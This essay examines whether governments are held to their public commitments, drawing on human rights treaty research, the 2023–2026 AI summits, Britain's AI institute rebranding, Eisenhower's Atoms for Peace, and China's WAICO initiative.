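Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested whether ratifying human rights treaties changes what governments do. They followed 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and scored each on a five-point scale for murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, mainly using US State Department reports. They compared these scores with how many of six core UN human rights treaties a state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organizations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to. They also controlled for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression.

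The table gives their estimates of how likely an otherwise average state was to practise widespread repression, the middle score on the scale:

| Type of state | Ties to international NGOs | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | None | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy | Strong | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy | None | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy | Strong | 14% | 26% |

Ratification is associated with more repression in every row, and ties to NGOs with less. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratifying can replace action, because a government that has signed looks legitimate and others find it harder to press for more. But the evidence for harm is fragile. Ratifications and reported repression both rose over these decades, so a comparison across years can make one trend look like the effect of the other. When the researchers added a separate effect for each year and left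 out past repression, the estimated harm halved and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They also could not tell whether governments were using the treaties to hide repression or were getting worse anyway. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that ratification alone did not help.

The benefit of NGO ties held up under the same check. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe a "paradox of empty promises," in which governments ratify human rights treaties for show but in doing so give activists a standard to use against them. In Chile, for example, activists worked with Amnesty International to publicize the government's forced disappearances.

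Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, was more hopeful because she considered who would enforce a treaty at home. Citizens need both a motive to demand a right and the means to do it. Those in stable democracies have the means but already enjoy most of the rights, while those in stable autocracies have a strong motive but little chance of success. Simmons therefore expected treaties to help most in countries between these two extremes. Her statistics and case studies showed that ratification improved practices on average, especially in those countries, on measures that included torture, civil rights and the rights of women and children. She argues that a treaty can change what legislators debate, give people grounds to sue and help them organize.

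*Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012), a follow-up article, describes an experiment on whether people object when their government breaks a treaty. Between 2005 and 2011, Simmons asked well-informed opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia whether their government should follow rules against the psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. A random half also read that the Convention against Torture, which their country had ratified, outlawed such abuse. The results suggested that people who knew of the commitment held their government to it. This counts against the experiments that Yoder cites, although voters may care more about a rule against torture than about a pledge of restraint to a rival.

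Simmons disagrees with Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's 2005 study about the average effect of treaties and about where to look for it, since the study found the same pattern in democracies and autocracies. Both agree that treaties do little unless people outside the government take them up. For AI, Simmons's reasoning may give more hope for stable democracies than it does for human rights in general. Citizens there have courts but few settled rights against automated decisions, so they have both the means and a motive to hold their governments to their promises. Her reasoning gives less hope for military AI, because the people it endangers are often foreigners who cannot vote or easily sue.

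### Conditions for entrapment

It is hard to hold a government to a vague promise. Schimmelfennig says that a clear and consistent standard leaves less room to argue about what it requires. The right of any European state to apply for membership was clear enough for Hungary to invoke. A promise of "trustworthy AI" is much easier to reinterpret, and a critic who quotes it must first persuade people that it forbids something.

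The government must also care what those who hear the accusation think of it. France softened its position on enlargement partly because it feared losing the sympathy of Central European societies. The same accusation from a country whose opinion France did not value would probably have achieved little.

States are held to such promises only if someone with access to the decision keeps pressing them. In Simmons's account, domestic groups do this by going to court, lobbying legislators or protesting. But the pressure needn't come from voters. Public support for European enlargement was low, and no government risked losing an election by opposing it, but the Commission and the German government pressed for it from within the negotiations. Campaigners against a secret military programme usually have neither these domestic channels nor a place in the decision-making.

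Legal force helps hold states to their promises but may not be essential. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies accepted human rights provisions that were not legally binding, and dissidents then held them to those provisions. Simmons accepts that such texts can raise expectations much as treaties do. She adds that in some countries people can invoke a treaty in court, but not a declaration.

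Finally, the leader has to mind being called a hypocrite. Hubert Védrine, an adviser to President Mitterrand, recalled in his memoirs that Mitterrand felt morally awkward while resisting enlargement. Shaming does not work on a leader who feels no such awkwardness and whose supporters don't care either.

### Dropping the claim

A leader can escape the charge of hypocrisy by no longer claiming to be responsible. Mitterrand could not easily do this, because France's standing in the Community rested on the principle that critics were quoting. A great power whose standing rests on its army and its companies can reject the principle of AI safety much more easily. Critics can then no longer put pressure on it by pointing out that its actions contradict its words.

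Critics who press a hypocritical state to match its actions to its words therefore risk that it will change the words instead, which is often easier. If Western leaders had been ridiculed in the 1970s for promises to Eastern Europe that they could not keep, they might have stopped making them, and the applicants of the 1990s would have had fewer promises to cite. A government can also keep the phrase and change what it means, as the Pentagon later did with "responsible AI".

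A state that stops calling itself a responsible AI power loses whatever trust or trade it gained from the claim. Existing laws also stay in force, so judges can enforce a statute such as the EU's AI Act against a government that doesn't care about looking consistent, at least until legislators amend it.

### The AI summits, 2023–2026

Governments have met at four AI summits since 2023 and signed a new text at each, so comparing the texts shows whether their commitments grew firmer.

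| Summit | What governments signed | Major powers that did not sign | What companies pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of advanced AI (28 countries and the EU) | None | To let governments test new models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A ministerial statement on AI safety, innovation and inclusion (27 countries and the EU) | China | To publish safety frameworks and stay within limits on risk |
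| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (about 60 signatories) | United States, United Kingdom | No comparable safety pledge |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on AI's impact (about 90 signatories) | None | Two voluntary commitments |

Commitments became firmer between Bletchley and Seoul. At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul, they agreed to work on thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be too severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below such thresholds, which they would set themselves. This progression resembled the early steps towards EU enlargement, each of which made the next harder to refuse. But the firmest promise came from the companies. Governments took credit for it as hosts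 and sponsors, though they had not accepted the same restraint for their own programmes.

The progress stopped in Paris, where France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda well beyond safety. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported. The United States had endorsed safety texts at both earlier summits, but it declined to sign the Paris text and dropped its claim to be a responsible AI power instead of reinterpreting it. Britain also declined to sign, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain may have wanted stronger commitments, or it may have been looking for a polite way to side with Washington.

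Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, lists several possible causes for the change between Bletchley and Paris, including new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense of competition. For the United States, the change of government is the most obvious cause, since President Trump had taken office three weeks before Paris. This is an example of what Patell and Guest call type shift.

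The design of the AI summits made the change easy. Each summit has a new host, which chooses the theme and leads the drafting, so governments could sign something different in Paris without repealing what they had signed in Seoul. By contrast, the Commission kept enlargement on the agenda between European summits and could point to a treaty.

Almost everyone signed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, China, the EU and the UK (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organizations on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91, probably because some joined late. The declaration contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI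 but offers no binding steps* (2026). The whole Bletchley summit had been about safety, but in the New Delhi declaration trustworthiness shares one of seven pillars with energy efficiency (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Because signing required nothing of the United States, its signature is little evidence of whether Washington had changed its mind since Paris.

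During the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter Chinese AI efforts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India was thus presenting the world with a declaration about sharing AI's benefits while agreeing to help Washington counter China, which had also signed it. This is close to organized hypocrisy, since each act had a different audience. But India broke no promise, because the declaration was too general to rule out joining the alliance.

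### Britain's change from safety to security and growth

Britain had presented itself as a leader in AI safety. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, said he wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, and his government founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in 2024, put more emphasis on growth. In January 2025 it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan to expand computing power and spread the use of AI through the economy. In February, days after the Paris summit, it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

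The government insisted that the institute's work would not change. But Politico observed, according to Tech Brew, that new wording on the institute's website matched themes in Vance's speech. If the work did stay the same, Britain had changed only its wording to suit a new audience. In that case, the government may have been doing more for safety than it claimed, whereas critics usually accuse states of doing less.

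The new language did narrow what critics could demand. The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system could reasonably have asked an institute for AI safety to look into such systems, but an institute for AI security could reply that this was not its job.

Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, which was more specific than anything in the summit texts. British voters, journalists and members of parliament could quote this promise back to ministers, but the government had not introduced a bill when it renamed the institute. A specific promise to a domestic audience may achieve little if few people base their vote on it.

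The United States went further than Britain. When Britain renamed its institute, Tech Brew reported that the Trump administration was about to make deep cuts to the American AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

When a government stops professing concern about AI safety, advocates have to appeal to its other aims. Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce the risks of AI and also serve those aims, provided that advocates are honest about both. A minister who cares only about growth and national security still has reason to track what new models can do and to prepare for an AI-assisted attack on the country's infrastructure. Whittlestone also advises drafting regulations in advance, so they are ready if an accident renews governments' interest.

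## Atoms for Peace: promoting peaceful use while the arsenal grew

It is too early to know what the AI summits will lead to, but the United States made a comparable claim about atomic energy in 1953 and has since declassified much of what it was doing at the time. On 8 December that year, President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the atom should serve medicine, farming and electricity. The Eisenhower Library describes this as his most important nuclear initiative. Over the next seven years, the American stockpile grew by more than 17,000 warheads. Atoms for Peace, the programme that followed the speech, spread reactors around the world and led to the agency that now inspects civilian nuclear plants.

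### From Operation Candor to the United Nations

The speech grew out of a plan to tell Americans how dangerous nuclear war would be. A panel of advisers chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had urged the government to be franker, and in 1953 Eisenhower's staff prepared a series of broadcasts called Operation Candor. The early drafts described destruction and offered little hope. On 8 August, the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov announced that his country had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Two days later Charles Norberg (1953), an adviser on the project, proposed using the announcement to draw attention to American scientific and industrial strength.

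Eisenhower wanted something more hopeful to say. In September he suggested that both powers give the UN some of their fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor. Lewis Strauss (1953), the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, assessed the idea for him in a secret memorandum on 17 September. Aides were still preparing the text of the speech on the flight to New York. In a recollection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reprinted fifteen years later, Eisenhower described the Secretary of State, Strauss and "my principal adviser on 'Propaganda'", C. D. Jackson, copying and stapling pages while the plane circled the city. Jackson had worked on psychological warfare in the Second World War.

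In the *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material to an international agency under the UN. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for peaceful uses, especially to bring electricity to countries that lacked it. Governments would decide how much to contribute in private talks. He expected early contributions to be "small in quantity" and saw a great advantage in starting without worldwide inspection, which the two sides had never agreed on. He said that any plan he took to Congress should, among other aims, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles.

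This promise did not forbid anything, so the United States could give the agency as much uranium as it liked and still make more for itself. Eisenhower openly told the delegates that the American stockpile "increases daily" and that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the armed services.

### The New Look

Less than six weeks earlier, Eisenhower had approved a strategy that depended on those weapons. The National Security Council (1953) adopted it on 29 October, and the resulting paper, NSC 162/2, is dated 30 October. The strategy became known as the New Look. The official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986) describes it as favouring retaliatory striking power, mainly atomic, at the expense of balanced conventional forces. It appealed to Eisenhower partly because he feared that the cost of a large army would damage the economy. According to the State Department's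 published record of the Council's discussion, one point of the draft was the "normalization of atomic weapons".

The paper committed the United States, if fighting broke out, to consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Smith's *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State to the President* (1953) records that the State and Defense departments then disagreed about what this meant. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's account of a meeting in Bermuda three days before the speech, Eisenhower said that people increasingly regarded nuclear weapons as part of conventional armament. His view worried his closest ally, Winston Churchill, who feared that using them in Korea might start a wider war in which London could be destroyed.

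The peaceful programme and the New Look suited different audiences, as the theory of organized hypocrisy would predict. The case is unusual, though, because Eisenhower described the military buildup and made the peaceful offer in the same speech.

### Warheads and uranium

Outsiders could not measure the buildup at the time. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the stockpile figures for these years in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The first two rows below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the third comes from *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the department's official history of the material.

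| | 1953 | 1960 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the stockpile | 1,169 | 18,638 | 16 times |
| Explosive power of the stockpile, in megatons | 72.8 | 20,491 | 281 times |
| Highly enriched uranium produced in the year, in tonnes | 7.3 | 95.8 | 13 times |

The arsenal's explosive power grew much faster than the number of warheads because hydrogen bombs were replacing atomic ones. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily.

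Most of the new uranium came from plants that the government had decided to build before Eisenhower spoke. After the Korean War began in 1950, the government enlarged the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and started building two more, in Kentucky and Ohio. The speech therefore didn't cause the expansion, which continued afterward.

The United States offered far more uranium for peaceful use than a research reactor needed, but the amount was small compared with this production. In 1956 the government set aside 20,000 kg of uranium-235 for other countries and the same amount for civilian use at home. From 1954 to 1960, American plants produced highly enriched uranium containing about 340,000 kg of uranium-235, so the foreign offer equaled roughly 6% of that amount.

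Actual exports were slower still. The United States exported 25.6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for peaceful purposes from 1957 to 1996, according to the second part of the Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*. That is little more than a quarter of what it produced in 1960 alone.

These comparisons are rough. Some of the highly enriched uranium went to naval and research reactors, and some fuelled reactors that made other bomb materials. The export total also excludes the low-enriched uranium that power stations use. But no reasonable adjustment would suggest that the peaceful programme took much material away from the military one.

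### Why Eisenhower made the offer

Historians disagree about Eisenhower's motives. In *Total Cold War* (2006), Kenneth Osgood treats Atoms for Peace largely as psychological warfare. The government could calm Americans and Europeans who would have to live with a larger arsenal by associating the atom with medicine and cheap power. It also needed an answer to Moscow, which in September 1953 had again called for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons. Eisenhower could not accept a ban without abandoning the New Look, but he could appear to take the initiative by proposing a pool of uranium.

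Other historians emphasize commerce and influence. John Krige describes the UN scientific conference in Geneva in August 1955, where the Americans displayed a working reactor and afterwards sold it to Switzerland. In his account, the conference's openness also helped American officials find out what Soviet scientists knew. By then, Congress had changed the law to let private companies own reactors and to let the government share more nuclear technology abroad. In his 2021 book *The Wretched Atom*, Jacob Darwin Hamblin argues that Washington's promises of better crops and abundant energy to poorer countries gave the United States political leverage and helped it secure raw materials, including uranium.

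Eisenhower also seems to have hoped that the pool would reduce the Soviet threat. A lecture by Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a teaching site, explains the military reasoning. In 1950, American planners worried about the Soviet Union having 200 atomic bombs, which they expected by mid-1954. They used that number because they expected only about half the bombs to reach their targets. Their strategy paper, NSC 68, noted that eliminating stocks of fissile material and limiting production might delay that date indefinitely, but this would have required destroying the plants that made the material. Under Eisenhower's plan, the Soviet Union would give up uranium without closing any plants, so the pool could delay the danger only if Moscow gave up uranium faster than it could replace it.

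Eisenhower thought the terms would favour the United States. When he first raised the idea, he proposed an amount that his country could spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

Eisenhower's offer was weakened as a costly signal because a state with a large stockpile could give up uranium more easily, whether or not it was sincere. A Soviet refusal would have shown that Moscow had less uranium to spare, but very little about whether it wanted peace.

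The same problem affected Eisenhower's later proposal that both sides stop making fissile material for weapons. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* quotes him as saying that a halt would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability". The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asked why his country should accept a halt when the Americans had been producing the material for five years longer. Eisenhower could have sincerely wanted a less dangerous world and also wanted the United States to stay ahead. In a memorandum to Jackson at the end of December 1953, he supported carrying out the next steps of the initiative immediately, but he also questioned nuclear disarmament and ordered further study of atomic strategy.

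### Reactors, training and inspectors

The Soviet Union did not join the pool, and the disarmament part of the plan was never carried out, but the civilian part grew quickly. In June 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries, and that year a school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago began training foreign scientists and engineers. The Soviet Union announced its own nuclear assistance to China and Eastern Europe. Each power was now promoting peaceful reactors partly to reach other countries before its rival did, so a programme meant to ease the arms race had started a smaller race to supply civilian nuclear technology.

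In 1954, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov warned US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that reactors would spread material usable in bombs. Gerard Smith, who advised Dulles on atomic energy, later recalled having to explain to him that Molotov was right. A reactor that burns uranium also makes plutonium, which chemists can extract for weapons.

Despite these doubts, the Soviet Union joined the United States and ten other countries in drafting a charter for the IAEA in 1956. A conference of about 80 countries approved it that October, and the agency came into being in July 1957. Supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers, so the agency did not become the uranium bank that Eisenhower had described. Its lasting function was inspection, which he had recommended postponing. Under the agency's safeguards, a state reports its nuclear material and inspectors check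 that none has gone missing.

At first the inspectors could examine only what a state or its supplier had placed under safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty allowed five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to keep their weapons, but obliged all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

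Even these inspections could miss secret plants, as American officials had foreseen. Three weeks after the speech, Bowie's *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* (1953) explained that complete control must cover the production, storage and use of atomic materials, including production in secret plants. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities for years without uncovering its weapons programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work in states that accepted those powers.

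### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India is the clearest case against Atoms for Peace. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to accept inspections. It used the reactor to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who helped draft American non-proliferation law, argued in a 2003 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Atoms for Peace had sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Training also contributed to the spread. Munir Ahmad Khan, who studied at Argonne, later led Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission while it was working on a bomb.

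The exported uranium itself probably did less damage. Almost all of it went to Western Europe, Canada and Japan. The Department of Energy's tables list 33 kg for South Africa, 19 kg for Israel and 6 kg each for Iran and Pakistan. South Africa, Israel and Pakistan later built bombs, but they relied on material they made themselves, though Israel used a reactor from France.

In a 2009 article, *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a military threat. He argues that this help gives a state trained people and equipment, which make a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a leader who had dismissed the idea may reconsider it.

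This finding has two main difficulties. The first is that assistance may go to countries that were already likely to seek a bomb, because governments that want one may seek civilian help as a first step, and suppliers often help friendly countries that face dangerous enemies. Fuhrmann took account of threats in his analysis, but nobody can measure a government's private intentions well. The second is that his 2,000 agreements include many kinds of help. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) attributes much of the danger to a narrower group of transfers, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

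In a further reply, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. These programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract attention and leave a state dependent on foreign fuel and equipment that sanctions could cut off. Miller studied energy programmes rather than assistance agreements, so his result does not directly refute Fuhrmann's. Together, the two findings suggest that assistance is most dangerous when the recipient is under threat and nobody can inspect the results or withdraw supplies. India came close to meeting these conditions in the 1950s and 1960s.

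Suppliers have since become more careful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, no state with enrichment or plutonium-extraction technology planned to transfer it, so the technology might not spread to more countries as feared.

### Whom the promise constrained

The American arsenal kept growing for fourteen years after the speech. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts its peak at 31,255 warheads in 1967. The NPT's disarmament clause had little visible effect at first. The stockpile fell by about 15% between 1970 and 1989, from 26,008 warheads to 22,217, and then by almost half in the next four years, to 11,511. The end of the Cold War explains this timing much better than the clause, which the United States had accepted two decades earlier.

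States without nuclear weapons accepted the heavier constraint, since inspectors entered their plants while the founding powers kept their bombs. But the system also came to bind the United States in some ways. The United States opened some civilian plants to the IAEA, excluding any of direct importance to national security. In 1978, after India's nuclear test, Congress made most new exports of reactors and fuel conditional on inspections of everything nuclear in the buying country. The government had previously sold reactors without this condition. After the law passed, American firms lost sales to less demanding competitors.

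Non-nuclear states regularly cite the NPT's disarmament clause against the nuclear powers, much as applicants to the European Union cited old speeches about a united continent. They have had less success, because the nuclear powers can always say that they are still negotiating. American officials still feel obliged to show progress. When the Department of Energy released its records of retired warheads, it hoped they would show non-nuclear states that the United States had "acted responsibly". In 2024 it cited NPT commitments when it published newer figures. Outsiders could partly check these claims, whereas nobody could check the claims of 1953.

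Atoms for Peace served as cover for the American nuclear buildup in its first decade, whether or not Eisenhower intended it to. Much of its value came later, from an inspectorate that was almost an afterthought in his speech. It took seventeen years, a new treaty and Soviet cooperation before inspectors could examine all the nuclear material in most of the countries they were meant to restrain.

### Comparison with AI

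In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI. That year Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that checking agreements on AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones, at least for systems that need thousands of specialized chips. But governments would first have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. He also recommended setting up an incomplete system early, so that governments could close its gaps once they had the political will. The IAEA's history supports this advice, since the agency existed for thirteen years before the NPT gave it most of its work.

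Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they have no comparable test for the purpose of a data centre, which, as Daley pointed out, may serve both commercial and military users. A trained model is even harder to control, because anyone who obtains a copy can make as many more as they like, whereas a country that receives 6 kg of uranium cannot duplicate it.

Even uranium proved hard to count. *Obstacles to U.S. Ability To Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982), a report by GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, called the central computer system for tracking these exports "incomplete and inaccurate". More than thirty years later, the trade publication Breaking Energy highlighted an official report in which regulators could not reconcile the records for about 1,600 kg. Inside the United States, the gap between recorded and measured stocks had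 reached 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 by 1996. The IAEA treats 25 kg as enough for a possible bomb. Most of the gap probably reflects imprecise measurement and material stuck in pipes. An inspector of AI chips should expect some unexplained differences too.

The political lesson about leaders may carry over more directly. China has as much reason to distrust an American proposal to freeze AI development as the Soviet Union had to distrust one to halt uranium production, especially when the US Treasury Secretary says his country can hold talks because it is ahead. An offer to share a technology's benefits also still appeals to countries that lack it, and China is making one through its proposed world AI organization.

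The largest difference between Atoms for Peace and AI is ownership. In 1953 the American government owned all the fissile material in the country, so Eisenhower could offer some of it to the UN without asking a company. Private firms now own most of the AI chips and the most capable models in the United States. A president who promised to share or limit these would need the firms' consent or a law compelling the firms to comply.

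## China as a "responsible major country"

China's nearest equivalent to Eisenhower's offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. That evening he told Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, that China had promoted the organization "as a responsible major country". He said it would let every country, especially in the Global South, benefit equally from AI and would prevent an "intelligence divide". 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports the conversation.

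The Chinese phrase is *fuzeren daguo*. Scholars often translate *daguo* as "great power", but the Chinese government prefers "major country", because it associates great powers with dominating smaller countries.

### The phrase before AI

Chinese officials began to use the phrase "responsible major country" regularly in the late 1990s. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 drove down currencies from Thailand to South Korea, which made Chinese exports relatively expensive, and many investors expected China to devalue the renminbi. China's leaders promised not to and kept their word, and both their neighbours and Washington praised them for it. Chinese exporters would have welcomed a devaluation, and anyone could check the exchange rate to see whether China was keeping its promise. China also had its own reasons to keep it, since a devaluation might have set off another round of devaluations across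 Asia and endangered the currency of Hong Kong, which Beijing had just taken back from Britain.

In 2005 Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder". He meant that China should help maintain the international system it had profited from, for instance by putting pressure on North Korea and Iran. This made Washington the judge of China's conduct. Chinese officials describing a responsible major country are more likely to mention peacekeeping troops, development loans and vaccines, and to stress that China does not interfere in other countries' affairs. They treat responsibility mainly as a matter of what a state provides, as judged by the countries that receive it.

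China applied this language to military AI before it offered the world a general policy on AI governance. In a position paper submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021, it urged all countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage. China did not say which of its own projects this would affect.

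### The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and one day after the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips. Several provisions read as a reply to those controls. China opposed both "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. It also called for tests matched to the level of risk, AI that always remains under human control and, as it had before, prudence in military use.

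Nearly all of this takes the form "we should" or "all countries should", so the Initiative sets no standards specific to China. One provision would still restrain China if anyone enforced it: countries should not use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other states' internal affairs. But the Initiative does not specify who decides whether a state has done so.

In the Initiative's most ambitious sentence, China supported discussions within the United Nations "to establish an international institution to govern AI". The line also appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

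China released the Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan, *Winning the Race*, and the contrast suited Beijing. *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as potentially "an international public good" that brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Most of its thirteen points concern spreading AI through digital infrastructure, shared data, industrial uses, common standards and training for poorer countries. The point on safety recommends risk assessments, the exchange of information about threats, and emergency procedures. It sets no level of risk at which a developer would have to stop, although governments at the Seoul summit had at least agreed to work on defining one.

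On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. In the 2023 Initiative, China had wanted to discuss an institution to "govern" AI. The organization China later founded has "cooperation" in its name and is independent of the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of the Initiative.

### What the members of WAICO agreed to

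Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Another eight, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The number of founding members later reached 38. Neither source lists the United States, which has the most capable AI companies, as a signatory.

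China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and governance and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary mentions no limit on what members may build, no inspections and no voting rules. The agreement may still contain them, since a press summary could leave out how members vote. It would be stranger to leave out a duty to admit inspectors, which would be the most newsworthy part of the treaty. Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, so outsiders can check its terms.

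Descriptions from other members also suggest that the organization is a body for sharing technology. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru also lists joint research and education and the use of AI in industry and medicine.

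Kazakhstan's government put the draft agreement out for public comment in July. According to Mail.ru, the government said members would work out common approaches to the safe development of AI "exclusively for civilian purposes". If the final text kept that limit, China can comply fully with the agreement without changing anything in its armed forces. The EU similarly exempted military systems from its AI Act.

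The next day Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His speech contained a stronger statement about danger than any in the summary of the agreement. MIRI quotes him as calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

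Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in the same sitting as a revised water law and a law on Antarctica. The ratification decision is one sentence long. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that being first to ratify showed China's "sincere willingness and firm commitment", according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily* made the same argument and pointed out that China had taken less than four months to ratify.

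China's quick ratification is weak evidence of sincerity because, on the published description, the agreement requires it to give up very little. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is the government that other members notify when they accept the agreement, so it gains influence if the organization works. It would have ratified just as quickly if it were developing AI as fast as it could. The broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month, and few people would take that as a sign of Russian restraint.

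WAICO could still become more important than its founders' first descriptions suggest, as the IAEA did. For that to happen, its members would have to grant it powers of inspection, and China, at least, would have to open its most advanced laboratories. If China did so voluntarily, its claim to be responsible would be much easier to believe, because it would be giving up real secrets.

### The rules that bind Chinese companies

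China regulated chatbots and recommendation algorithms before most Western governments did, and companies that ignore its rules can lose their right to operate. Madeline Carr, a professor of global politics at University College London, argued in *The Conversation* in October 2026 that China already has rules for AI. She is right, and it is inaccurate to describe a lawless Chinese industry racing a regulated Western one. Which dangers China's rules address is a separate question.

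| Measure | In force since | Binding on companies? | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Yes | Services that can sway public opinion |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Yes | Fabricated images, sound, video and text |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | Training data and output of public services |
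| Measures on labelling | September 2025 | Yes | Visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content |
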